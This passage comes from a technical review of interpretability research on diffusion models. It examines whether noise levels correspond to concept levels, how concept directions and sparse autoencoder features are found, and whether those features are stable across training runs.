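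The agreement extends across architectures. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, compared seven models trained on CIFAR-10, including U-Nets and a transformer. For each pair of models, they generated images from the same 10,000 noise draws and counted how often a copy-detection network gave the two images a similarity above 0.6. Even the two models that agreed least exceeded this threshold on about 70% of the draws. Variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks, which are older kinds of image generator, rarely showed such agreement.

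Shared outputs are no better evidence than shared noise codes that all the networks have learned the same concepts. The outputs of the two networks in the example of eyes and fur would match perfectly, although one network keeps the concepts separate and the other mixes them.

Much of the agreement doesn't even require concepts. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, compared trained networks with the best linear denoiser, which uses only the mean m and covariance Σ of the training images:

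estimate = m + Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹(y − m)

Along each principal axis of the data, this formula keeps a fraction λ/(λ + σ²) of the deviation from the mean, where λ is the variance along that axis. At σ = 1, it keeps 80% where the variance is 4 and 20% where the variance is 0.25. The only information it uses about eyes or faces is how pixel values vary together.

Wang and colleagues divided 60,000 small face photographs into two halves and trained a U-Net and a transformer on each. The linear formula gave almost the same images for both halves, and these visibly resembled the networks' images. When the researchers sorted the photographs so that the halves differed in mean or variance, the networks' images were much less similar between halves. But sorting can also change which kinds of faces each half contains, so this experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of pixel statistics from that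 of concepts. The linear account is also incomplete. Images closer to the linear prediction were more similar between halves, but the correlation was only 0.24, or about 6% of the variation.

The agreement also weakens near the clean image. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, again trained pairs of networks on separate sets of 100,000 faces, and compared the directions in which the two networks in each pair moved a noisy image. The directions were very similar at σ = 1, but at σ = 0.001 their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.55. On the hierarchical reading, the detailed concepts should be found at low noise, so shared outputs are weakest as evidence for those concepts. The 0.55 may not mean that the networks learned different concepts, though. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level.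 Pavlova and Wei also found that below σ = 0.05 denoising moved images further from the clean originals.

Different architectures appear to reach similar outputs from different starting points. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that their U-Nets remove noise by shrinking it along wave-like patterns that follow the contours of the image, and partly keep these patterns even on images for which other patterns would work better. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) reports a similar preference in untrained U-Nets but apparently not in transformers.

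The difference can show up in use. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues had their models fill in missing parts of images, agreement stayed strong among U-Nets and among transformers but dropped between the two. They suspect this happened because the method gives the networks unfamiliar inputs or because it uses derivatives of their outputs. Either explanation is relevant to steering, which also moves a network away from the inputs and activations that occurred in training.

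Comparing activations would test the claim about concepts more directly. One could train several networks until their outputs match, record their activations on the same noisy images, and find the best one-to-one pairing between those activations or features extracted from them. If they matched only after a linear transformation, each network could be mixing the concepts differently, and at most one network could have the right variables. A close one-to-one match would show that training tends to produce particular variables. These could still be wrong if the networks share a bias, so the test would also need images whose true concepts are known.

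## Whether noise level corresponds to concept level

Neither theorem includes noise, so support for the idea that high noise levels correspond to abstract concepts and low ones to details has to come from experiments. Some researchers change the prompt partway through generation. Others add noise to a photograph, remove it and look at what has changed.

### Changing the prompt partway through

Kong, Chen and colleagues generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 50 steps and tested how late they could add a word to the prompt and still see its effect. They started with a prompt for a cartoon tree and added "dog" at step 0, 5 or 15. A dog appeared only if the word was added at step 0, whereas "wide eyes" also worked at step 5. They concluded that "dog" is the higher-level concept, and they ranked six concepts this way: dog, tree, eyes, ears, branch and leaf.

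Another test started from a picture of a person. Adding a sketch style at step 10 and wide eyes at step 20 produced a picture with both. When the order was swapped, the sketch style was missing.

The evidence consists of example pictures, with no success rates over many prompts and random seeds, and the two tests are hard to reconcile. "Dog" failed at step 5 but "sketch" worked at step 10, so by this measure "sketch" is a lower-level concept than "dog", even though a style affects the whole picture. "Wide eyes" worked at step 20 for the person but apparently not at step 15 in the cartoon, so how late a concept can be added seems to depend on the picture as well as the concept. Adding a dog also means making room for a new object, while widening the eyes presumably alters an animal already there.

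Kong, Chen and colleagues also directly changed the output of the U-Net's encoder half, which tests their claim about internal features more directly. Changes at the very start of generation altered an animal's breed or species, or a person's gender. Changes made when 60% of the noising time remained altered a dog's collar, a cat's eyes or the pattern on a shirt. These results, too, are a few selected examples.

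Their last piece of evidence concerns the sparse connections that their theorem requires. They recorded the network's attention weights, which determine how much each location takes in from other locations, and measured how many were below 1/4096, the weight each cell of a 64 × 64 grid would get from a location that attended equally to all of them. The share of these weak weights grew as generation went on, and the researchers inferred that connections become sparser and more local towards the bottom of the hierarchy. A simpler explanation is that attention spreads widely when the image is nearly all noise because no location stands out, while in a nearly finished picture a patch of fur can attend mostly to the few other patches that resemble it. Attention also connects locations in an image rather than the concepts that the theorem is about.

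### A grammar whose class vanishes suddenly

Forward-backward experiments provide more systematic evidence. To find out what a hierarchy should look like in such an experiment, Sclocchi and colleagues first studied artificial data with known hidden variables. Their random hierarchy model works like a grammar:

1. Pick one of v equally likely classes.
2. Replace the class with a string of s symbols, chosen at random from the m strings that belong to that class.
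3. Replace each symbol with a string in the same way, and continue for L levels. The symbols at the bottom are the data.

No two symbols on the same level share a string, so anyone who knows the rules can work out the class from clean data. With v = 32, s = 2 and m = 8, the grammar uses 256 of the 1,024 possible pairs of symbols, a fraction f = 1/4.

The hidden variables form a tree, so the belief propagation algorithm can compute the exact probability of each value of each variable, given noisy data. It passes probabilities up from the data to the class and back down. A perfect diffusion model would generate new data according to the same probabilities.

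Let p be the average probability that the evidence from below gives to the correct symbol at one level. One level up, it becomes approximately

p_next = [p^s + f·k·(1 − p^s)] / [p^s + f·(1 − p^s)], where k = (m − 1)/(mv − 1)

Suppose the grammar above has ten levels and the noisy data give the correct bottom symbol a probability of 35%. Applying the formula ten times gives the correct class a probability of 97%. If the starting value is 25%, the result is 3%, which is no better than guessing among 32 classes. This abrupt change, which physicists call a phase transition, occurs at a starting value of about 29% and becomes sharper as the tree gets deeper.

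The threshold exists because most pairs of symbols never occur. If one symbol in a pair is uncertain, its neighbour rules out most of the alternatives, so small errors disappear on the way up the tree. This works only if s·f is less than 1 (here it is 0.5). If s·f is greater than 1, errors spread instead, and in a very deep tree even slight noise hides the class.

The bottom symbols change gradually as noise increases, with no such threshold. Even when the class is recovered no more often than chance, each bottom symbol is still recovered more than a quarter of the time, over eight times the rate expected from guessing.

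This only partly matches the account from Kong, Chen and colleagues, in which noise obscures details first and abstract concepts remain even at the highest noise levels. As that account predicts, the details change below the threshold while the class stays the same, but above the threshold the class is lost while some of the details remain. If photographs behave like the grammar, we should not expect to find the most abstract concepts of the original image at the highest noise levels.

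### Noising and denoising photographs

Sclocchi and colleagues then tested 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, ten from each of its 1,000 classes. They used a diffusion model that receives no class label, and noised and denoised the photographs for varying numbers of steps out of 1,000. To compare the original and new images, they measured the cosine similarity between the two images' activations in each layer of ConvNeXt, a separate network trained to classify images. ConvNeXt's early layers respond to local features, and its final layer scores the classes.

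At about half the noising time, the similarity of the class scores dropped sharply. Similarity in the early layers changed more smoothly and became the highest around the same point. Three classifiers with a different design, ResNet, gave the same qualitative result. In the pictures, a dog turned into a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears, and a car turned into a sofa with armrests shaped like the headlights. Sclocchi and colleagues explicitly disagree with an early paper on diffusion models, which had reported that only large-scale features survive heavy noise.

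The sudden change of class also occurs in data without a hierarchy, so it is not evidence of one. When the researchers ran the same test on 1,024-dimensional data that formed just two round clusters, one for each class, the class similarity again dropped, at about 60% of the noising time. But similarity at the classifier's other layers dropped with it, and the curves never crossed.

The crossing is therefore the more informative result, but data without a hierarchy could produce it too. Suppose each photograph shows an animal against a background whose colour is unrelated to the animal. The background fills most of the picture, so its colour survives more noise than the animal. Denoising from heavy noise would then change the animal and keep the colour, and layers that respond to colour would stay similar after the class had changed. The two clusters had no such independent features, so they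 don't rule out this explanation.

### Patches that change together

A more distinctive prediction of the grammar is that the blocks of changed data should grow near the threshold. Higher and higher hidden symbols in the tree begin to change there, and when a high symbol changes, all the data below it tend to change together. In *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) looked for such blocks.

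For each position i in the data, let σ_i be 1 if its symbol changed and −1 if it did not. The researchers repeat the experiment many times from the same starting point and compute the covariance of σ_i and σ_j over the runs. C_ij is the average of this covariance over starting points. The dynamical susceptibility is

χ = (sum of C_ij over all pairs i, j, including i = j) / (sum of C_ii over all i)

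χ measures the size of the blocks of positions that change together. It is 1 if every position changes independently, and 10 if positions change in separate blocks of ten.

According to the theory, in an infinitely deep tree, the distance over which changes are correlated grows without limit as the noise approaches the threshold. The simulations used trees with nine levels and 512 positions, and a noise scale from 0 (the data are certain) to 1 (the data contain no information). The susceptibility peaked at about 0.74, where the class also disappeared.

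They divided each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and described each patch by its embedding, a list of numbers from an image encoder called CLIP. They used the size of the change in a patch's embedding in place of σ_i. They used 344 photographs, with 128 runs for each. The susceptibility peaked between 60% and 70% of the noising time. The class similarity, averaged over 10,000 photographs, dropped at about 60% of that time.

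They found a similar peak in text. In their language model, adding noise means hiding words at random. The peak came when about 60% of the words were hidden, where changes were correlated over seven or eight words.

The peak is good evidence that some variable affects many patches at once, but weaker evidence of a hierarchy with several levels. Consider pictures with 49 patches and a class, with no levels in between. If the class changes, every patch changes. Otherwise, each patch changes independently with probability u. If the class changes with probability q, then

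χ = 1 + 48 · (1 − u)·q / [1 − (1 − q)·(1 − u)]

Both probabilities rise with noise, but q rises more abruptly because all the patches contain evidence about the class. Some illustrative values:

| Noise | q | u | χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.01 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| At the class transition | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6 |
| High | 0.99 | 0.9 | 5.8 |

So a class with independent details is enough to produce a peak. Intermediate levels should be visible in how the correlation changes with distance. In the example, distant patches are as strongly correlated as neighbouring ones, while in the grammar the correlation falls with distance and its range grows near the threshold. The correlation between patches of photographs did fall with distance, roughly as a power law at the peak. But a 7 × 7 grid only covers distances from one to about eight patches, a short range for establishing a power law.

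CLIP may add to the effect. Its patch embeddings come from the encoder's last layer, after the encoder has mixed information from across the image, so a patch's embedding can change when a different part of the image changes. Repeating the measurement with an encoder that processes each patch separately would show how much this mixing contributes.

### Noise hides fine patterns first

Much of the coarse-to-fine order has an explanation that doesn't involve concepts. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that span the whole picture to fine ones that change from pixel to pixel. In photographs the broad patterns are far stronger, but the usual noise is equally strong at every scale. Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, give the signal-to-noise ratio of a pattern whose strength varies across images with variance C:

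ratio = a_t · C / (1 − a_t)

Here a_t is again the share of the image's variance that remains at step t. A fine pattern with C = 0.01 becomes weaker than the noise as soon as a_t falls below 0.99, while a broad pattern with C = 100 does so only when a_t falls below about 0.01. Generation reverses the noising process, so it settles the broad patterns first. Rissanen, Heinonen and Solin described this effect in 2022 and, according to Falck and colleagues, proposed a generator that uses it explicitly.

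This could explain why some words must be added to the prompt earlier than others. Adding a dog changes the picture's broad patterns, so "dog" must enter the prompt before those settle. Wide eyes change finer patterns, which settle later. This may also explain why edits changed a breed early on and a collar later. Stable Diffusion adds noise to an autoencoder's code rather than to pixels, but the code keeps the picture's spatial layout, so the argument probably applies there too.

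One could separate the effects of size and abstraction by choosing prompts in which they conflict, such as a tiny dog in the distance and a single eye that fills the frame. The dog would have to be in the prompt earlier than the eye if abstraction determines how early a concept is needed, and later if size does.

The frequency explanation is incomplete. In their follow-up, Sclocchi and colleagues analysed a Gaussian random field, a random texture with strong broad patterns and weak fine ones. It has no objects or classes, so it cannot show a sudden change of class. At each noise level, denoising recovers the patterns broader than some cutoff and replaces the finer ones. The cutoff moves steadily towards broader patterns as noise increases, so the blocks of change keep growing and the susceptibility is highest at the maximum noise, with no peak at intermediate noise levels.

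So frequencies alone explain neither the sudden change of class nor the peak in the middle. The peak in text supports this, since hiding words at random doesn't remove fine patterns before broad ones. The comparison between the texture and photographs is inexact, because the researchers measured the texture's own values instead of CLIP embeddings. It is less clear whether frequencies alone explain the crossing of the ConvNeXt curves, because broad patches of colour and rough outlines survive heavy noise. This may be how a butterfly in one example came to have a leopard's colours and dark spots.

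However, frequencies and classes together may explain all these results. Frequencies would explain why layout comes before detail, and classes would explain the sudden change and the peak. If so, the photographs provide good evidence of variables that affect large parts of an image, but little evidence that these variables form a hierarchy with many levels. Sclocchi and colleagues regard the frequency and hierarchy accounts as complementary, with the first describing an image's geometry and the second its meaning.

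Falck and colleagues tested whether generation needs the coarse-to-fine order at all. They replaced the usual noise with noise whose strength at each frequency matches the strength of the images there, so that every frequency fades at the same rate. They trained U-Nets with both kinds of noise on three data sets and matched the average signal-to-noise ratio at each step in two ways. The scores below are for 1,000 sampling steps. They measure how far the generated images are from real ones in the feature space of a trained classifier, so lower is better:

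| Images | Usual noise, first match | Equal fading, first match | Usual noise, second match | Equal fading, second match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 17.7 | 15.7 | 13.9 | 13.6 |
| CelebA faces, 64 × 64 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 10.4 |
| Churches, 128 × 128 | 23.2 | 19.8 | 20.1 | 24.1 |

The results are mixed, but overall the models without a frequency order performed about as well as those with one. Many attempts to reverse the order so that fine patterns come first failed, although Falck and colleagues can't prove that it is impossible.

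The correspondence between noise levels and scales therefore depends partly on how the noise was designed. If the hierarchy of concepts is a property of the photographs, some of it should remain when the noise is changed. A forward-backward experiment on one of the equal-fading models would test this. If the class still changed suddenly and the susceptibility still peaked in the middle, the order in which frequencies fade could not be the cause. If eyes and collars settled at the same time as breeds in this experiment, the apparent ranking of concepts would have been a ranking by size.

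### Peaks that merge as noise grows

In *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) look for concepts in the distribution of noisy images. A diffusion model's output gives the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. Following that direction repeatedly leads to a peak, or mode, where no small change makes the image more probable. Unlike random images from the distribution, these peaks look like clean pictures, and the researchers treat them as prototypes of concepts.

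On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the peaks at low noise resembled individual items. With more noise, they merged into fewer, more general shapes, until only something like the main types of clothing remained. Wang, Gupta and colleagues see this as a hierarchy of concepts in the model, but they support this only with pictures and do not measure how well the merged groups match the true classes.

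Adding noise to any distribution blurs it, and its peaks merge as the noise grows. For example, if four images are represented by the numbers 0, 1, 10 and 11, the peaks at 0 and 1 merge when the standard deviation of the noise reaches 0.5, as do those at 10 and 11. The two remaining peaks merge when it reaches about 5. Points scattered at random would also merge in stages. The order depends on distances between images, so a white shirt may merge with a white dress before it merges with a black shirt. This merging is a kind of hierarchical clustering, and whether the clusters match concepts depends on whether pixel distances reflect conceptual similarity.

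The practical results are stronger for simple images than for faces. Wang, Gupta and colleagues trained one model on images of coloured digits that included 120 of the 160 combinations of digit, digit colour and background colour. From a single picture of a missing combination, they found peaks at several noise levels, selected three and combined them to guide the model in generating new pictures. They compared these with other real images of that combination, using an F1 score that measures both realism and coverage of the real images. The method scored 63%, while guidance by the most similar training combination scored 6.5%.

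For faces with combinations of 14 attributes, the method scored 15.6%, below the 20.2% scored by adding slight random variation to the given picture. Fine-tuning the model on the method's own images raised the scores to 76.3% for digits and 24.7% for faces.

Even the success with digits provides little evidence about separate concepts. Each prototype is a whole picture, and Wang, Gupta and colleagues report that the prototypes already had the right digit and both colours. The method therefore found pictures similar to the given one and didn't isolate "cyan" or "seven". The peaks are also images, not activations, so they don't directly show what the network represents internally.

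### From the data to the network

The same is true of the forward-backward experiments, which compare images before and after denoising using features from ConvNeXt and CLIP, not from the diffusion model. Two networks that denoise identically would give identical results even if they mixed the concepts differently internally. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) accordingly presents the phase transition as support for a compositional structure in natural data, which is a claim about photographs and text, not about the model's latents.

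Because the grammar is hierarchical, knowing the class helps predict the lowest-level symbols at noise levels just below the threshold, so a network that denoises well there must have information about the class in its activations, in some form. Sclocchi and colleagues cite a proof that U-Nets can approximate belief propagation, the ideal denoising method for the grammar, but leave open whether a trained U-Net does so. Even if it does, its activations might mix the probabilities that belief propagation computes, so that no single feature reveals them.

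Beyond the class transition, the activations of an encoder that receives only a noisy photograph can't contain more information about the original class than the noisy pixels do. If a feature at very high noise seems to represent "dog", the information may come from the caption, or the feature may respond to a dog-like arrangement of broad patterns.

A hierarchy in the data also doesn't mean that the theorems apply. The theory of Kong, Chen and colleagues requires every combination of high-level and low-level concepts to have a positive probability. The grammar violates this condition because each string belongs to only one symbol on the level above, so most combinations never occur. The phase transition even depends on permitted strings being rare. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover the best-understood example of a link between noise levels and concept levels.

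A more direct test would run a diffusion model without captions on photographs whose breeds, coat colours and backgrounds are known. At each noise level, one could train a simple classifier to identify each of these from the bottleneck features, and compare its accuracy with that of a strong classifier given the noisy image itself. If the interpretation by Kong, Chen and colleagues is right, breed should remain readable at noise levels where coat colour no longer is. The grammar model suggests that accuracy on breed should fall abruptly to chance while some lower-level features stay readable. The frequency explanation predicts that broad features, such as background colour, should outlast small ones, whatever their level of abstraction.

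## Finding concept directions and sparse features

A classifier can test whether breed is readable from a network's activations, but only if someone has already labelled the breeds. To discover concepts without labels, or to change them during generation, researchers look for directions in the activations that each correspond to a concept. They mostly use the bottleneck features or sparse autoencoders. Both approaches find directions that change pictures in recognisable ways. It is much less clear whether these directions are the right ones, or whether a second run would find them again.

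### Directions in the bottleneck features

Kwon, Jeong and Uh start from a description such as "smiling". They look for a shift in the bottleneck features that makes the picture fit the description better, as measured by CLIP, which compares pictures with text. Haas and colleagues make a face smile by adding a difference vector to the bottleneck features.

Applying such a shift takes some care. In DDIM sampling, the next image is the sum of two terms:

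x_{t−1} = √a_{t−1} · (predicted x_0) + √(1 − a_{t−1}) · (predicted noise)

Shifting the features changes the predicted noise and therefore the predicted x_0, but the two changes have opposite effects on the denoising step. Suppose a is 0.50 at the current step and 0.52 at the next. Raising the predicted noise by 1 then changes the predicted-x_0 term by −0.72 and the noise term by +0.69, so the edit almost disappears. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) describes how Kwon and colleagues use the shifted features only in the predicted-x_0 term, which in this example makes the effect of the step about 25 times larger. They edit only the noisier part of the process. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) still builds on this procedure.

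A working smile direction doesn't show that the network keeps smiles separate from other concepts. In the earlier example, the encoder computes e + f and e − f, where e is eye colour and f is fur colour, so each feature mixes the two concepts. Raising both features by the same amount still raises e and leaves f unchanged. A search guided by the words "blue eyes" would therefore find a direction that changes only eye colour, but the separation would come from the words that guide the search.

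### The directions that change the features most

Park and colleagues do without such guidance. Let h be the bottleneck features that the network computes from a noisy image x, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to x. A small change v in the image then changes the features by J·v. The method looks for the changes with the largest effect:

1. Find the unit vector v_1 that makes ‖J·v‖ as large as possible.
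2. Find the unit vector v_2 that does the same among all vectors perpendicular to v_1.
3. Continue until there are, for example, 50 directions.

These are the leading right singular vectors of J. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, J would have over a billion entries, so computing it in full is impractical. Park and colleagues instead use the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by J and then by its transpose, and rescales it, until it converges to v_1.

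To edit a photograph, the method converts it to noise with DDIM, denoises it to step t, moves x_t along one of the directions, and finishes the generation. Someone then has to interpret the direction by looking at the result. Edits at the start of generation changed traits such as age or species, while edits made when 60% of the noising time remained changed a nose's colour or a facial expression.

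For a given network, image and step, the singular vectors are unique up to sign, as long as no two have equally strong effects. But only the strength of their effects and the requirement that they be at right angles to each other determine them, and neither is necessarily connected to the factors behind the image.

The singular vectors of J can mix the factors even when the bottleneck has recovered them perfectly. In the earlier mixing, x1 = 2·s1 + s2 and x2 = s2, perfect recovery means that h1 = s1 and h2 = s2. Then J = [[0.5, −0.5], [0, 1]], and its leading singular vector is (−0.23, 0.97). Moving the image one unit along it changes s1 by −0.60 and s2 by 0.97. Moving one unit along the other singular vector, (0.97, 0.23), changes them by 0.37 and 0.23. Singular vectors are always perpendicular, but the image changes that affect only one factor, (1, 0) for s1 and (1, 1) for s2, are 45 degrees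 apart, so the singular vectors can't match both.

The result also depends on units. If the network stored 10·s1 instead of s1, the leading direction would turn by 31 degrees, even though the stored information would be the same.

Park and colleagues suggest that the method separates attributes to some extent, but acknowledge that the separation is imperfect. One direction that added a beard also turned a woman into a man, which they attribute to the rarity of bearded women in the training data. The directions also depend on the picture and the prompt. With the prompt "lion", the top three directions all led to lion-like changes. Directions from one picture worked well on others at the start of generation, but less well with 60% of the noising time left. As generation went on, the directions shifted from broad patterns to fine ones, which fits the frequency explanation of why layout comes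 before detail.

Some researchers edit the network's weights instead of its activations. A low-rank edit replaces a weight matrix W with W + B·A, where B has only r columns and A only r rows, so the edit can change the layer's output in at most r directions. Kong, Chen and colleagues found that concepts at different levels suit edits of different rank. One might expect this if concepts form a hierarchy, but the best rank could also depend on how much of the picture a concept changes. The r directions aren't unique, since B·A equals (B·R⁻¹)·(R·A) for any invertible matrix R.

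### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

Ideally, training a sparse autoencoder would minimise

‖v − v̂‖² + λ · (number of active features)

where v is an activation vector, v̂ is its reconstruction from a few learned directions, and λ sets the price of each active feature. Gradient-based training can't handle the count directly, because small changes to the weights usually leave it unchanged. One solution is to penalise the sum of the features' absolute values instead, which is called an L1 penalty. Another is the top-K rule: compute all the features, keep the K largest and set the rest to zero. With K = 2, the values (2.1, 0.3, 1.4, −0.5, 0.9) become (2.1, 0, 1.4, 0, 0). Training then needs no penalty, only the reconstruction error.

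Some features may stop activating entirely. To reactivate them, *One-Step is Enough* adds a second loss term, weighted at 1/32, that trains inactive features to reconstruct the activations.

A sparse autoencoder can recover concept directions that singular vectors miss. Suppose each patch of a picture shows either an eye or fur, so e or f is always zero. In the network that computes e + f and e − f, the eye patches lie on a line in the direction (1, 1), and the fur patches lie on a line in the direction (1, −1). With K = 1, these are the only two directions that reconstruct every patch perfectly, so the autoencoder undoes the network's mixing. This is the best reason to hope that sparse features match real concepts, but the argument depends on the concepts adding linearly in the activations and not always occurring together.

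### Sparse features in image generators

*One-Step is Enough*, by Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, studies SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that can generate a picture in a single step. They used 1.5 million prompts to train autoencoders on what four of the U-Net's transformer blocks add to the activations. Each autoencoder had 5,120 features in the main experiments.

One test of whether a feature responds to one kind of content was the average CLIP similarity between ten pictures drawn at random from the 5% that activated it most. In the best block, features averaged 0.76, compared with 0.65 for the block's individual neurons, 0.57 for random pictures and 0.89 for pictures from the same prompt. The advantage over neurons was smallest at the bottleneck, where features averaged 0.70 and neurons 0.67.

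They also transferred features between two generations, for example from a picture of a pig to one of a bunny. In eight of nine kinds of edit, sparse features brought the picture closer to the desired description than neurons did for the same amount of change. The exception was deleting an object, which sometimes moved elsewhere instead. Adding the whole activation vector, without an autoencoder, also worked very well, though not quite as well as the sparse features.

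These edits rarely relied on the bottleneck block. Surkov and colleagues suggest that a block before it determines the composition, while one after it adds colour and style. If so, a network can work from coarse to fine across its layers at a single noise level. Their autoencoders also worked on the 20-step version of Stable Diffusion XL without retraining. The active features settled quickly and then changed little from one step to the next, although small changes can add up over many steps.

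In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last of 50 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They labelled features automatically by comparing where each feature was active with where a detector found objects. They then used the features to predict where each object in a prompt would appear. At the first step, the overlap between predicted and actual regions, divided by their combined area, averaged about 0.26, even though the network's estimate of the clean image showed nothing recognisable.

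The accuracy at the first step is more informative than the higher accuracy at the last step. By the last step, the objects are visible in the input, so even an untrained network might preserve their outlines. At the first step, the input is pure noise, so the prediction has to depend on what the trained network does with the noise and the prompt.

The researchers also edited the features in two tests. In the first, they tried to confine each of ten objects to a chosen quarter of the picture. In the second, they tried to impose one of three styles or settings on 1,000 prompts, and they counted an edit as a success if the picture's CLIP similarity to the target rose at all.

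| Stage of the edit | Object in the chosen quarter | Picture closer to the chosen style |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% |
| Middle | 35% | 93% |
| Late | 23% | 78% |

Random placement would succeed 25% of the time, so only early edits controlled the layout well. Tinaz and colleagues conclude that layout comes first and that "more abstract and high-level concepts", such as artistic style, emerge later, at lower noise. This counts against the view that more abstract concepts form at higher noise. The comparison between stages isn't perfectly fair, because the placement edits were ten times as strong in the early stage as in the middle one.

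Their autoencoders also left much of the activity unexplained. At the bottleneck, with the prompt and K = 20, they explained 57% to 63% of the variance, so the rest may contain some concepts. Several features often responded to the same region, and others were active only at a corner or edge of the picture, regardless of what it showed. The researchers suspect that the autoencoder uses such features to reduce its error when it can't find K meaningful ones.

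A related method, SAeUron by Cywiński and Deja, uses one autoencoder for all steps to remove unwanted concepts from a generator.

Newer work has moved to transformers. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 autoencoders on two one-step diffusion transformers, varying the layer, the sparsity rule and the preprocessing. Some reconstructed the activations well while using only a small part of their dictionary (the list of learned directions), so low reconstruction error doesn't show that an autoencoder has found many usable concepts.

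Xu and colleagues then tried to make 1,000 specific changes, such as turning a dress red, each with a single feature. They chose the feature by comparing the requested text with the image patches that most activated each candidate. The best setup achieved 86% of the improvement produced by a direction computed with access to a target picture. This figure uses the edit strength that worked best in each case, chosen afterwards. In one example, doubling the strength brought no further improvement but nearly doubled the change outside the dress.

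### Repeating the training

If sparse features are the network's real variables, retraining the autoencoder should find them again. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this on language models. They trained two top-K autoencoders with about 32,000 features on one layer of the small model Pythia 160M. Both received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

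The researchers paired the features one-to-one to maximize total similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the direction that detects the feature and the direction that reconstructs it. Only 42% of the features were shared. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of one run's features appeared in no other run. Many of these unmatched features still had convincing explanations.

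Other studies report better agreement. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes its training as robust across two seeds, and Paulo and Belrose mention earlier work in which over 90% of features matched. Those autoencoders were smaller and used an L1 penalty instead of top-K. Paulo and Belrose confirm that overlap is higher with L1 training and lower with larger dictionaries.

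The problem also affects vision models. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared four runs on DINOv2, a network trained on images. After the best one-to-one matching of directions between runs, the average cosine similarity was 0.54 for top-K autoencoders and above 0.9 for two older methods, which reconstructed the activations less accurately. Requiring each learned direction to stay close to a weighted average of real activations raised the similarity to 0.93 and barely affected reconstruction.

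Greater stability doesn't necessarily mean more accurate concepts, because any rule that narrows the choice of directions will make different runs produce more similar results, whether or not it favours the true directions. The starting point may also increase stability, since the published pseudocode starts each direction at the centre of a cluster of activations instead of at a random vector.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the features that do not reappear across training runs. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% in at most 5% of them. They required only the reconstructing directions to match, which is one reason agreement was better than on Pythia. Removing unstable features harmed reconstruction much less than removing stable ones,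 even though they removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower activity. With longer training, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

The unstable features differed between runs, but together they covered similar parts of the activation space. A simulation shows how this can happen. It used 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them in a single plane. Autoencoders reliably found the other 80, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions within a plane work almost equally well. Shades of fur colour could behave the same way if a network represents them in a plane.

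This resembles block-wise identifiability, in which variables can be recovered as a group but not individually. In GPT-2, however, the block is large, with the unstable features spanning around 60% of the available dimensions by a measure of effective dimension. We can therefore infer little about any one concept from knowing the block.

These results come from language models and image encoders, and denoising networks could be more or less stable. The same test on a diffusion model would take little compute. Tinaz and colleagues trained each bottleneck autoencoder in about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, so nine more runs on the same activations would take about three hours.

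### Features in untrained networks

Another check is to train autoencoders on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with their weights replaced by random numbers. A language model explained 100 features from each autoencoder, then tried to use each explanation to identify the text that activated the feature. In many settings, explanations for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones. When the researchers instead gave each word a new random input vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance.

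One possible reason is that the input itself contains sparse, interpretable structure, and a random network passes much of it on. For images, this could include edges, colours and textures.

In the trained models, though, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as abstract features should, while those in random networks mostly remained tied to one or a few words. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that when they trained autoencoders on a random GPT-2, the share of stable features collapsed, although the explanations could still score highly. Training therefore leaves recognisable traces in sparse features, but a high-scoring explanation isn't enough to detect them. A feature's label in Stable Diffusion would mean more if the same labelling procedure failed on a U-Net with random weights.

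### When the sparse solution is unique

Mathematicians have proved that sparse directions can be unique, up to their order and scale. Fel and colleagues cite theorems by Aharon and colleagues from 2006 and by Hillar and Sommer from 2015. A typical set of conditions is:

- Every activation vector is an exact sum of at most K of the true directions, each with its own weight.
- Any 2K of the directions are linearly independent. Otherwise some vectors would have two different descriptions with K features each.
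- The data include enough varied examples of the different combinations of features.

The bottleneck autoencoders of Tinaz and colleagues don't meet the first condition, because with K = 20 they leave around 40% of the variance unexplained. The second condition is plausible for unrelated concepts, because 40 random directions in a 1,280-dimensional space are almost certainly independent. But it fails if three or more related concepts lie in a plane, as in the simulation by Gerasimov and colleagues.

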